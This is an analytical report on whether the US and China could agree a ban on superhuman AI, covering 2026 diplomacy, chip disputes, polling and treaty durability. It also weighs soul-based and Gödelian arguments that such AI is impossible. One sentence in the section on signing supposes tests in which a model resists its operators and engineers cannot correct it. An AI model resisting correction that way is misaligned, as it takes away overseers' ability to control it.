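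The ministry also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, a spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", as 第一财经 reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). MIRI's proposed treaty begins with a council of only two countries. China might accept this because it would have a veto, but it would have to defend a private agreement with Washington to the countries it has told to work through the UN.

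The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Just before the talks, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

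Bessent said before the November summit that the dialogue would let the US and China share ways of testing AI and warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps would not limit what anyone could build, but shared tests could eventually help a ban by giving both governments the same evidence of danger.

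Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but the written statements after the talks didn't mention this, according to VOA. TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which military operations would count as major. Keeping a human involved in a decision to attack also wouldn't limit how intelligent the AI advising that person could be.

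Officials planned the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No agreement from that meeting seems to have become public by the start of December. The year's most important diplomatic results were therefore a plan to talk, an emergency channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. These could build some trust, but neither country has given up any part of the AI race.

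The race is also making the talks harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that the commerce ministry also threatened to retaliate. Information about who has chips and where they are could help inspectors enforce a ban, but China currently has good reason to hide it, because Washington would use it to cut off supplies.

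Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a trade dispute could end it. The current truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China has suspended its ban on selling some important minerals to the United States only until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Washington is also planning a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. But the link also lets each side offer concessions on tariffs, minerals or chips in return for concessions on AI, which might help if either wanted a treaty.

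### What the public would support

Americans generally prefer cautious development, but their support for a ban depends on what they are asked. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% therefore includes people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the result.

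Wording also affects support for a pause. In a 2023 YouGov survey, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how the question described it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used different wording that year and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Both polls found more support than opposition, but people would give up much less in a six-month pause than in decades without better AI.

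In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. About as many said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people evidently held both opinions. They might support a treaty that also bound China but oppose a law that stopped only American companies.

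Chinese people appear to be more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about ordinary products, so the results reveal little about attitudes to superhuman AI, but they do suggest that Chinese leaders are under less public pressure to restrain the industry.

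Public opinion on a ban would matter only if people cared enough to vote or protest over it. A US president needs two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a formal treaty. Even a popular ban would therefore need support from both parties, and some of the richest companies in the world would oppose it.

### Signing and staying

Leaders of both governments would have to stop believing that the builder of a superhuman AI could safely control it before they would sign a ban. A serious accident might convince them. So might tests that both countries could repeat, especially if a model resisted its operators and engineers repeatedly failed to correct it. General warnings from AI executives are weaker evidence, because they keep building more capable models.

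Each government would also need to believe that the other had changed its mind. Public speeches wouldn't be enough, since a government that wanted only its rival to stop would make the same speeches. Actions that required some sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre or switching off some chips before the treaty began, would be more convincing. The two governments could start with small, matching steps, so that neither lost much if the other failed to follow.

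China would probably want compensation for accepting limits while American companies had better chips and models. The United States could relax export controls on chips for permitted uses, or share the benefits of specialised AI. These concessions would be hard to offer while American officials regarded every improvement in Chinese AI as a threat, but much easier if both sides believed that winning the race to superhuman AI would be worse than having no race.

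A signatory could leave the ban for several reasons, most obviously evidence that the other side was cheating. Even uncertain evidence might be enough if leaders thought a secret project was close to success, because waiting for proof could mean losing the race. This fear would grow every year as training methods became cheaper. A war over Taiwan would also end most of the trust that inspections depend on.

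A treaty could fail without any cheating if leaders became less afraid. After twenty years without a catastrophe, a new government might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, even if the ban had prevented one. Better safety research could have a similar effect. If one government thought it had learned to control superhuman AI before the other was convinced, it would again see the technology as a prize, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

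Each country could reconsider the ban whenever its leadership changed. According to The Straits Times, Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them were in power. Trump has two years left in office. A forty-year ban would have to survive ten American presidential elections. If each winner had a 90% chance of keeping the United States in the treaty, the chance that the country stayed in for all forty years would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That figure does not include the chance that China would withdraw.

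## The argument that minds depend on a soul no machine can have

If the argument from the soul is right, nobody can build superhuman AI, whatever governments decide. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sentience or thought requires a non-physical soul.
2. Machines cannot have a non-physical soul.
3. Superhuman AI requires sentience or thought.
4. So there will be no superhuman AI.

The conclusion follows only if "sentience or thought" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. For example, if only feeling requires a soul, premise 3 has to be about feeling too. The first two premises are about what minds are and who can have one, so they can be tested separately from the third.

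### Three ideas of the soul

The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes held that mind and body are two different substances. He thought that the body takes up space and works like a machine, while the mind takes up no space and its whole nature is to think. He argued that the mind could exist without the body, starting from the fact that he could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking. His view is the classic form of substance dualism, which treats the soul as a non-physical thing distinct from the body.

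Descartes also predicted, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them into sensible answers to whatever people said to it. He reasoned that each part of a machine does one job, so a machine would need an impossible number of parts to cope with every situation. Chatbots now give such answers. A modern follower of Descartes can say that chatbots answer without thinking, but must then stop treating good conversation as evidence of a soul.

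Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian who built on Aristotle, instead saw the soul as the form of a living body, meaning what organises matter into a living thing of a particular kind. For him and his followers, the Thomists, oak trees and dogs have souls too, but those souls end when the organism dies. But humans can think about universals, such as triangles in general rather than one triangle on a page. Aquinas argued that no bodily organ could do this, because whatever is in an organ is particular. He concluded that the human intellect is immaterial and can survive death, although during life it needs the images that the senses and the brain supply.

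A Thomist can deny that a computer has a soul simply because it isn't alive. It is a collection of parts that engineers have arranged for their own purposes.

In the popular religious version, God gives an immortal soul to every human being and to nothing else. People who believe this usually rely on scripture or tradition rather than a theory of the mind, so it is often unclear what they think the soul does. It might be necessary for reasoning, for feeling, for free will or only for life after death. If it is necessary only for life after death, premise 1 is false.

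### Ross's argument about addition

The American philosopher James Ross gave Thomists a modern argument for premise 1 in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). Ross argues that formal thinking, such as adding numbers or drawing a logical conclusion, is determinate, which means that when a person adds, it is a definite fact that they are adding and not doing something else. He also argues that no physical process is determinate in this way. He concludes that formal thinking is not a physical process, or at least not only a physical process.

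Ross defended the second step using an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke had published ten years earlier. Kripke invented an operation called "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y*. Otherwise it equals 5. Suppose a calculator handles only numbers below 57 before it wears out. Every answer it ever gives fits both addition and quus. A longer record of answers wouldn't settle which operation the calculator performs, because any finite record fits infinitely many operations that differ somewhere beyond it.

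Physics alone doesn't settle which of the calculator's possible answers count as mistakes. It would have answered 125 if someone had asked it for 68 + 57, but it would also have given wrong answers if it had overheated or its battery had run low. People can call those answers mistakes because the designers meant the calculator to add. Ross concluded that a calculator only simulates addition, while a person who understands addition really adds.

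Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, which is a problem for Ross. Kripke could find nothing in a person's past behaviour or state of mind that settled whether they had meant addition or quus. Ross answered that nobody can consistently deny that people reason in determinate ways, because the denial would itself need an argument with a definite logical form. A critic can respond that people's arguments would be useful even if their reasoning followed the right pattern only in the cases that actually come up, which a physical brain could do.

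In 2011 Peter Dillard objected that Ross had confused what observers can discover with what is true. He argued that a machine could be performing one particular operation even if we can't tell which one from its behaviour. Edward Feser, a Thomist, replied two years later that Ross's point was about the physical facts themselves. Feser argued that even someone who knew all of these facts would find them compatible with more than one operation.

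Some philosophers think a system's history can supply the missing fact. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping is the reason hearts survived natural selection. Similarly, a circuit in the brain might count as adding because giving correct sums is the reason it exists. The philosopher Cutter points out in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* that an AI system could meet this condition too, since programmers sometimes create software by copying and varying the most successful programs over many generations. A defender of Ross would answer that an evolutionary history is also finite, so it too fits more than one operation.

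Philosophers still disagree about whether Ross's argument works. Even if it does, it concerns what counts as adding, not whether the answers are correct. By Ross's standard, no calculator has ever added two numbers, but calculators still outperform every human at arithmetic.

### The case for dualism

Dualists also argue for premise 1 from sentience. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she already knew all the physical facts, the new fact must be non-physical. Many physicalists, who believe that everything about the mind is physical, reply that Mary gains a new ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Jackson later became a physicalist.

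Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that anyone has a soul. It could equally support property dualism, the view that a physical brain has non-physical properties. Chalmers is a property dualist, and he thinks any system organised like a conscious human brain would be conscious, whatever its material. Someone who uses dualism to argue that machines can't have minds therefore needs a reason to believe in a soul as well as in non-physical properties.

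Cutter lists several reasons to believe in souls. If consciousness is a basic feature of the world, it should belong to something basic, and a soul without parts is a better candidate than a brain made of trillions of particles. A soul would also settle hard questions about identity. Suppose surgeons moved the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies, and both patients woke up. A physicalist might have to accept that there was no definite answer to which patient, if either, was the original person. Many people find that hard to believe about themselves. If there are souls, the answer depends on where the soul went.

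Souls would also solve what philosophers call the problem of the many. A brain without one of its atoms could still think, and so could the same brain without a different atom. One skull therefore contains a huge number of overlapping collections of atoms, each apparently as able to think as the others, but only one person seems to be there. If the thinker is a soul, we don't have to choose among the collections.

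None of these arguments comes close to proving dualism. A physicalist can reply that personal identity is sometimes vague, just as it can be vague whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship, and that words like "brain" are too imprecise to pick out one exact collection of atoms. But the arguments do give dualism support beyond religious tradition, and Cutter thinks it would be unreasonable to rule dualism out.

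### How a soul could move a body

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could move a body. He never gave a satisfactory answer. Philosophers have since become less troubled by the lack of a mechanism, because explanations of cause and effect have to stop somewhere, even in physics. The harder problem is that the soul seems to have nothing left to cause. Neurons fire because of electrical and chemical changes, which have physical causes of their own.

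Cutter imagines a being that knows every physical law and every physical fact about a brain. If souls affect bodies, this being will sometimes predict the brain's behaviour wrongly, because some neurons or atoms will do things that their physical causes don't explain. Cutter acknowledges that nobody has identified such an event in a human nervous system. That isn't strong evidence that none occur, since scientists can't yet track a whole human brain in enough detail. But physical explanations have worked in every part of the body that scientists understand well.

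Some dualists avoid the problem by holding that the soul has no effect on the body, or that every action has a sufficient physical cause as well as a mental one. Both positions fit the scientific evidence, but neither supports the argument against superhuman AI, because both imply that the human body would do everything it does now, including writing books and proving theorems, without the soul's help.

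### The dependence of thought on the brain

Brain damage can remove specific mental abilities. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. For the rest of his life Molaison could hold a conversation and remember much of his childhood, but he could hardly form any lasting memories of events. A stroke can take away a person's ability to speak or recognise faces while leaving other abilities intact. Dementia gradually destroys memory and judgement, and an anaesthetic can stop consciousness within a minute.

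Dualists usually reply that the soul uses the brain as an instrument, so brain damage hinders the soul as a broken piano hinders a pianist. Cutter describes some of what the brain might contribute, including stored memories and a kind of scratch pad for reasoning. This explains why brain damage would impair speech or memory, but it explains anaesthesia less well. A pianist whose piano breaks doesn't lose consciousness, so a soul that can think by itself ought to stay awake when a drug cuts it off from the body. Thomists have a better answer than Descartes, because they hold that the intellect has nothing to work on unless the brain supplies images.

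Both physicalism and dualism are therefore compatible with the medical evidence, but physicalism predicts it more directly. If an ability depends on a particular part of the brain, a soul doesn't provide it alone.

Philosophers are divided on the question, although most reject souls. In 2020 Chalmers and David Bourget surveyed about 1,800 English-speaking philosophers. About 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. Asked specifically about consciousness, 22% favoured dualism, but that figure includes property dualists, so the share who believe in a soul must be smaller. Premise 1 is a minority view among the people who have studied it most, but they have not refuted it.

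### Turing's reply to the theologians

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, addressed the religious version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), his paper on whether machines can think. He called it the "theological objection". It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

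Turing rejected all of this, but he tried to answer in theological terms. He argued that the objection seriously limits God's power. A believer may accept that God can't make one equal to two, because that is a contradiction, but should still believe that God could give an elephant a soul. We might expect God to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs. Turing thought the same could be true of a machine. Its builders would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. In both cases, he wrote, people would be "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

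The comparison with parents is the best part of the reply. In Catholic teaching, God creates each child's soul directly, and parents produce the body without needing to know anything about souls. If God also gave souls to suitable machines, engineers would need to build a suitable machine, but they wouldn't need to know how to make a soul.

Turing showed at most that God could give a machine a soul, not that God would. A believer can therefore weaken the premise from "machines cannot have souls" to "machines will not have souls", and the argument against superhuman AI works just as well. But the believer then needs some evidence of what God intends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds no particularly good reason to think that God would refuse souls to certain kinds of computers.

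Turing admitted that his reply was speculation and that theological arguments didn't impress him. He recalled that in Galileo's time people had quoted the Bible as proof that the Earth doesn't move. Most later writers have agreed that the theological objection is weak, but the philosopher and computer scientist Bringsjord (2010) defended it in *God, souls, and Turing* and concluded that Turing's reply fails.

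One reply to Turing is that a machine with a soul is a contradiction, like one equalling two, so God's inability to make such a machine does not limit God's power. A Thomist could say this because Thomists define a soul as the form of a living thing. But the claim may be true only because of that definition. Cutter suggests using another word, such as "spirit", for an immaterial thing that makes thought and consciousness possible. A machine with a spirit in that sense would not be an obvious contradiction.

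### Aliens and computers

Cutter, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university, takes the soul seriously. He argues that people who believe in human souls shouldn't be confident that machines will never have them. Suppose that humans have souls, and that engineers eventually build an AI that does more or less everything a typical human can do and whose internal organisation broadly resembles a brain's. Cutter thinks the probability that such an AI would have a soul is then more than about 25%, though not very high. On his figures, even someone certain that humans have souls should give premise 2 a probability of no more than about 75%.

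In his first argument, he imagines that we meet aliens with languages, governments, art and advanced machines. Their nervous systems process information roughly as ours do, but their bodies are made of green goo that contains no carbon. If we have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that the aliens have them too. A human-like AI would resemble us in the same ways and differ from us in the same way, by its material, so it would also be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that it has a soul.

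To escape this conclusion, a critic has to find a feature that a soul requires and that humans and the aliens have but the AI lacks. It can't be carbon, because the aliens don't have any. It can't be intelligent behaviour or the way the system processes information, because the AI has those. Cutter considers several other candidates.

One is life. If "life" means particular chemistry, such as DNA, the aliens may not be alive either. If it means more general abilities, such as taking in energy, growing, reproducing and keeping a stable internal state, future AI systems might have many of them. For example, a program can copy itself with small changes and expand onto new hardware. Whether something has a soul can't depend on how we use a word, but Cutter adds that whether something is alive partly can, as it arguably does for viruses.

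Another difference that might matter is that the aliens evolved, while people would have designed the AI. In reply, Cutter imagines scientists assembling a human embryo molecule by molecule in a laboratory. If it grew into a child exactly like any other, most people who believe in souls would think the child had one. So an artificial origin doesn't seem to rule out a soul.

Some Thomists would say that the child is a true unity, with a nature that directs its growth, while a computer is only a heap of parts. But we would judge the aliens to be true unities by watching them act intelligently, pursue goals and develop over time, and an AI could do all of that too. Cutter argues that deciding which things are true unities is as hard as deciding which have souls, and depends on the same evidence.

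Cutter's second argument is that a body probably receives a soul whenever it is fit to have one. A human body is fit because its senses can give the soul a detailed picture of the world, its brain can store memories for the soul to use, and its behaviour is varied enough to express what the soul thinks. A soul attached to a rock would learn almost nothing and could do nothing, which would explain why people have souls and rocks don't. A human-like AI would also be fit for a soul, because it would have senses, memory and varied behaviour. Cutter calls the link between fitness and souls speculative. This argument is weaker than the one about aliens, because God might have reasons for giving souls that are unrelated to fitness.

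### The best reply to Cutter

The most important difference between computers and living bodies may be that engineers design computers to be predictable. A digital chip keeps tiny random disturbances from affecting its results. If a soul changed any of those results, it would look like a hardware error. Nobody has checked a human brain as thoroughly as a chip, and we would be just as uncertain about the aliens' brains. A dualist who thinks souls affect bodies therefore has a reason to expect souls in humans and aliens but not in digital computers.

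Cutter accepts that this is a significant worry. He replies that a soul might make choices without making its behaviour unpredictable, and that future computers may not work like today's. He also suggests that a chip's physical state could predictably cause a state of the soul, which would then predictably cause the chip's next physical state. But in an ordinary chip, the first physical state already seems to be enough to produce the next one without a soul.

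He proposes an experiment that could provide some evidence. Researchers would run the same AI program with the same inputs on two computers that began in the same physical state. Suppose someone begins with a 50% probability that the AI has a soul, and expects different outputs half the time if it does and never if it doesn't. If the outputs were the same, the probability of a soul would fall to (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third. If they were different, it would rise to 100%. Researchers would first have to rule out ordinary causes of different outputs. Many AI programs choose their words partly at random, and small differences in the order of calculations can also change the output.

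The reply from predictability justifies thinking that a digital computer is less likely than an alien to have a soul. It is much less helpful to someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible, because it assumes that the chips alone would produce the AI's intelligent behaviour. To the extent that the reply succeeds, it weakens the case that the AI would need a soul to do its work.

### Why the argument appeals to people

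Belief in the soul is far more common among the public than among philosophers. In the Pew Research Center's survey of American religion in 2023 and 2024, 86% of adults said that people have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. This doesn't mean that they all accept premise 2. In a 2023 American survey by the Sentience Institute, about one in five adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Among philosophers in the 2020 survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious.

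Turing thought that fear explained much of the theological objection's popularity. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, which is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. Few people say this openly, but Turing thought it affected most people who considered the subject. He said that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to believe we are necessarily superior, because then nothing can take our place. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He thought consolation would be more suitable than a refutation.

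His explanation is plausible for some people, but it can't account for belief in the soul itself. Plato argued for an immortal soul more than two thousand years before anyone worried about computers. People also don't need to believe in a soul to feel that humans are special. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, a sympathetic response to the Pope's recent letter on AI from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation.

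Even where Turing was right about people's motives, he hadn't shown that their beliefs about the soul were wrong. A patient who badly wants a test result to be negative may still be healthy. People on the other side have motives too. Someone who has invested in an AI company would like to believe that superhuman AI is possible, and an atheist might enjoy seeing a machine discredit the Church. But a motive can make a belief's popularity weaker evidence that it is true. If most people would believe in a human ability that no machine could match whether or not it existed, their belief is little evidence that it exists.

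The fear is more reasonable as an argument about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the worries that thinking machines might replace, enslave or exterminate us. These might be good reasons not to build such machines, but they are not evidence that the machines are impossible. Someone who fears superhuman AI but believes that machines' lack of a soul will prevent it has less reason to support a treaty.

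### What the Vatican teaches

The Catholic Church has the most developed official teaching on AI and the soul. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had commissioned. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*, says the note's central claim is that intelligence in the fullest sense includes conscience, responsibility and spiritual openness to truth. On this account, AI can carry out tasks but doesn't think.

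The Vatican's note also describes artificial general intelligence, in a passage reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), as a hypothetical form of AI "that would match or surpass human intelligence". It mentions that some scientists and futurists are optimistic about it, but neither predicts that it will arrive nor calls it impossible. The Vatican objects to people looking to AI for the meaning and fulfilment they should seek in God, and calls it idolatry to put something humans made in God's place. That objection applies however powerful the machine is.

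Pope Leo XIV went further in an encyclical, a letter with more authority than a departmental note. According to Esparza (2026), in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on AI*, no pope had written about AI at such length before. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence and often surpass it in speed and computational capacity, but have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and lack a conscience. He wrote that they may simulate understanding but "do not understand what they produce", and that what developers call learning is statistical adaptation, which can be very effective without any inner growth.

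All of this describes the AI systems of 2026. Leo warned that any statement about AI could quickly become outdated, and that even the people who design these systems only partly understand them. He set no upper limit on what AI might be able to do. He also asked for strong laws, independent oversight, sometimes a slower pace, and an end to the race for ever more powerful algorithms. These requests would make little sense if he thought the lack of a soul would keep AI weak.

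The Church therefore holds that AI is not a person, but does not claim that powerful AI will never come. Catholic teaching supports something close to the first two premises, at least for thought in the full human sense, but neither document contains the third. A Catholic can believe that no machine will ever have a soul and still expect machines to outperform every human at chemistry, war or law.

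## Whether superhuman performance needs anything non-mechanical

The third premise of the soul argument, that superhuman AI requires sentience or thought, is the hardest to defend. Superhuman AI is defined only by how well a system performs, so a soul matters only if it contributes something to performance that nothing else could.

### A dilemma about behaviour

If the soul doesn't change what a person's body does, people would do the same work without one, and so would a machine that reproduced the brain's physical processes.

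If the soul does change behaviour, the brain must sometimes do things that its physical causes don't explain. Nobody has identified such an event. To prevent superhuman AI, these events would also have to affect intellectual work. If the soul only helped people resist temptation, for example, neurons alone would still explain how people do chemistry.

For the soul to prevent superhuman AI, a machine must also be unable to imitate the soul's effects. If they looked random, a random number generator could imitate them. Turing pointed out that an observer usually can't tell whether a machine contains a random element, since a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π can produce a similar effect. If the effects followed a pattern, a machine could learn it from examples. Language models already learn from text that, on this view, people wrote with the help of their souls.

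A dualist can answer that the soul's effects are neither random nor regular, because the soul responds to reasons. On this view, a mathematician accepts a proof because she sees that it is valid, not because of chance or a rule. This is the most promising version of the argument, and some of its best-known defenders don't mention souls.

### Emulating a brain

Chalmers's emulation argument for expecting AI directly contradicts the idea that the brain does something no machine can imitate. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely) before long, and that an emulation would count as AI.

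Chalmers supported the first premise by noting that every organ seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems no exception. For the second, he argued that a computer can in principle simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The third follows from his decision to measure intelligence by behaviour.

In his later reply to critics, Chalmers suggested a cautious timetable, though he admitted that his estimates were not science. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for its interactions with a body and an environment.

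One objection is that the nervous system isn't digital. A tiny error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what the next neuron does, so a digital copy would soon behave differently from the original. Turing replied that the copy doesn't have to match the original exactly. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inaccurate answers. A digital computer asked for the value of π could imitate the analyser by answering 3.14 with a probability of 55% and otherwise choosing 3.12, 3.13, 3.15 or 3.16. An observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. An emulated mathematician might not have the same idea on the same day as the original, but could be just as good at mathematics.

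An emulation would only be as intelligent as the person it copied. Chalmers accepted that beyond a certain point, making it more accurate wouldn't make it cleverer. But people could speed it up, copy it like any other program, and experiment with changes to its structure.

The main way to resist the argument is to deny that the brain is a mechanical system. This requires a strong form of dualism, in which something non-physical substantially affects the brain. Chalmers saw little evidence for such dualism. Even if consciousness does affect behaviour, he saw little reason to think that a machine couldn't reproduce its role. He added that people know too little about the brain and consciousness to consider the matter "entirely settled".

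That admission leaves room for the soul argument without supporting it. Its defenders still need evidence that an undiscovered process exists and is essential to intellectual work. They would also have to rule out other ways of building AI. The companies trying to build superhuman AI don't emulate brains, so they could succeed even if emulation proved impossible.

### Gödel's theorem and human insight

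The most famous secular argument that people can do something machines can't comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some truths of arithmetic.

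Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a fixed set of operations and starting assumptions, so a formal system can represent everything it is able to prove.
2. If the system is consistent and can do arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement *G* that means "this system cannot prove *G*".
3. The system can't prove *G* without contradicting itself.
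4. Since *G* means exactly that, *G* is true.
5. A person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true.
6. So for any such machine, there is a truth that a person can see and the machine can't prove.

An engineer could add *G* to the machine's assumptions, but that would create a different machine with a new unprovable statement. Lucas pointed out that even a machine that automatically adds an infinite series of these statements still has one it can't prove.

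Turing had answered a similar argument eleven years earlier. He agreed that any particular machine has limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect was free of them. He thought people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine fails. Outwitting one machine also doesn't mean outwitting all machines at once, and another machine might be cleverer than the person.

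Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, so a single difference was enough for him, however trivial. He accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects" and still fail on its own Gödel statement. Superhuman AI only has to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, so it could exist even if Lucas was right.

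Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated artificial system might begin to have a mind of its own. He would have called such a system a mind rather than a machine, but the name doesn't affect whether one will be built.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

The most common objection to Lucas concerns step 5. A person can conclude that *G* is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including *G*. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If the human mind were such a system, people couldn't prove their own consistency, and so far nobody has done so.

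In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that a formal system matching the human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. People can find the Gödel statement for a short list of axioms, but that doesn't mean they could find the one for a system that matches their own minds. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Their help might make the statement easier to write down, but people would still need to know that the system was consistent to conclude that the statement was true.

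Lucas argued that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they give up a contradiction when they notice it. He also thought people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all, but that assumption could be false even if it is necessary. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took eleven years for another mathematician to find the mistake. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes people's uncertainty about their own reasoning as a core objection to the whole line of argument.

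People seem to have blind spots like the machine's. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can assert it without contradiction. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a mental power that Lucas lacks.

### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. The second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a version that doesn't require anyone to examine a complicated system and see that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, summarised it roughly as follows:

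1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all of my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so *F* is sound.
3. Let *F*′ be *F* plus the assumption "I am *F*". If that assumption is true, *F*′ is sound too.
4. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of *F*′ is true.
5. *F*′ can't prove that statement.
6. But *F*′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out from the assumption that I am *F*, so there is a contradiction.
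7. Therefore no formal system captures all of my reasoning.

Chalmers took this version more seriously than the earlier ones but rejected the claim in step 2 that one knows one's own reasoning is sound. Developing a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim can lead to a contradiction by itself, even for a reasoner that isn't a computer.

Suppose a statement *H* is true exactly when the reasoner considering it doesn't believe *H*. A reasoner who believed *H* could notice that it did and deduce that *H* was false, which would make it inconsistent. So a reasoner who is certain of its own consistency can conclude that it doesn't believe *H*. But then it can deduce that *H* is true, so it now believes *H* and has contradicted itself. Chalmers concluded that people may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

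Penrose (1996) answered that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner judges only certain mathematical statements, such as the claim that a particular computation never stops. *H* is not one of these, so the reasoner never has to say whether *H* is true. He thought his argument needed the reasoner to be sound only about these statements.

Logicians have found problems with that argument too. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that it seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting those notions either make Penrose's reasoning invalid or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system with suitable notions of truth and provability and proved within it a more cautious conclusion that Gödel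 had drawn.

Gödel concluded in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within mathematics, or there are some mathematical problems that people can never solve. His theorem alone doesn't determine which. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) explains that the debate concerns an idealised mind and an idealised machine. Real mathematicians can complete only a finite number of proofs in their lifetimes, and a machine could outperform the best of them even if there were statements it couldn't prove.

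*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the argument differently, claiming that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency under a definition other than Gödel's. If this is right, machines don't have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose describe. The other objections don't depend on this claim.

Penrose went on to suggest that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Stanley Klein doubted this partly because the brain is so warm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if Penrose is right, these processes are physical. Chalmers replied that engineers could in principle build artificial systems that use them. Such systems might need new hardware, which could delay superhuman AI considerably but would not make it impossible.

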